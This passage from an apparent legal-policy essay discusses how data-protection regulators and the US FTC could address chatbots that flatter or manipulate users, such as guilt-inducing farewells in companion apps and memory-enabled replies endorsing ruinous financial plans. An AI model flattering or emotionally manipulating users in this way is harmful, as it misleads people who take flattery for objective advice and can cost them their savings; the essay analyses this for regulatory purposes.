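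But an agreement binds only the company that made it. The public does not learn how the regulator weighed the interests on each side, and no court checks whether the regulator was right. This matters more for fairness than for most other duties in the GDPR, because companies have to learn what "fairly" means largely from decided cases, whereas Article 13 lists what they must tell people.

### Replies that flatter or manipulate

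The OpenAI, Replika and Belgian decisions were about how companies obtained and used data and what they told people. None of the three penalised a company because its chatbot had flattered or manipulated someone. Breaches involving data use and disclosure are easier to prove than manipulation. An authority can find a privacy policy inadequate by reading it, but showing that a chatbot's reply misled a user requires evidence about the model, the conversation and the effect on that user.

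Authorities could avoid part of this difficulty by following the TikTok decision, in which the EDPB judged the two pop-ups from their wording and layout alone. An authority could judge a companion app's guilt-inducing farewell in the same way, since its purpose is clear from the text. This would be harder with a reply such as "your plan is brave", which may be good advice to one user and ruinous to another. The authority would need to compare replies across many plans.

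Supervision may be the more practical route. Before a company launches a memory feature, the DPC could ask how often the chatbot endorses bad plans with memory on and with it off. Suppose the rates are 60% with memory on and 45% with it off. The company would then have to explain why it needs to use emotional disclosures in conversations about money, and it could not later claim it was unaware of the risk. The DPC would not have to decide in advance exactly how much flattery is unfair.

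In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry into AI companies is based on a different law, the ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is unfair under that law if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The test does not depend on personal data or on what people expected when they supplied it. The man's lost savings would be a substantial injury, and the main dispute would probably be whether he could reasonably have avoided it. The company would say that he was free to ignore the chatbot. But people are unlikely to guard against flattery that they mistake for an objective opinion, and many participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues made that mistake.
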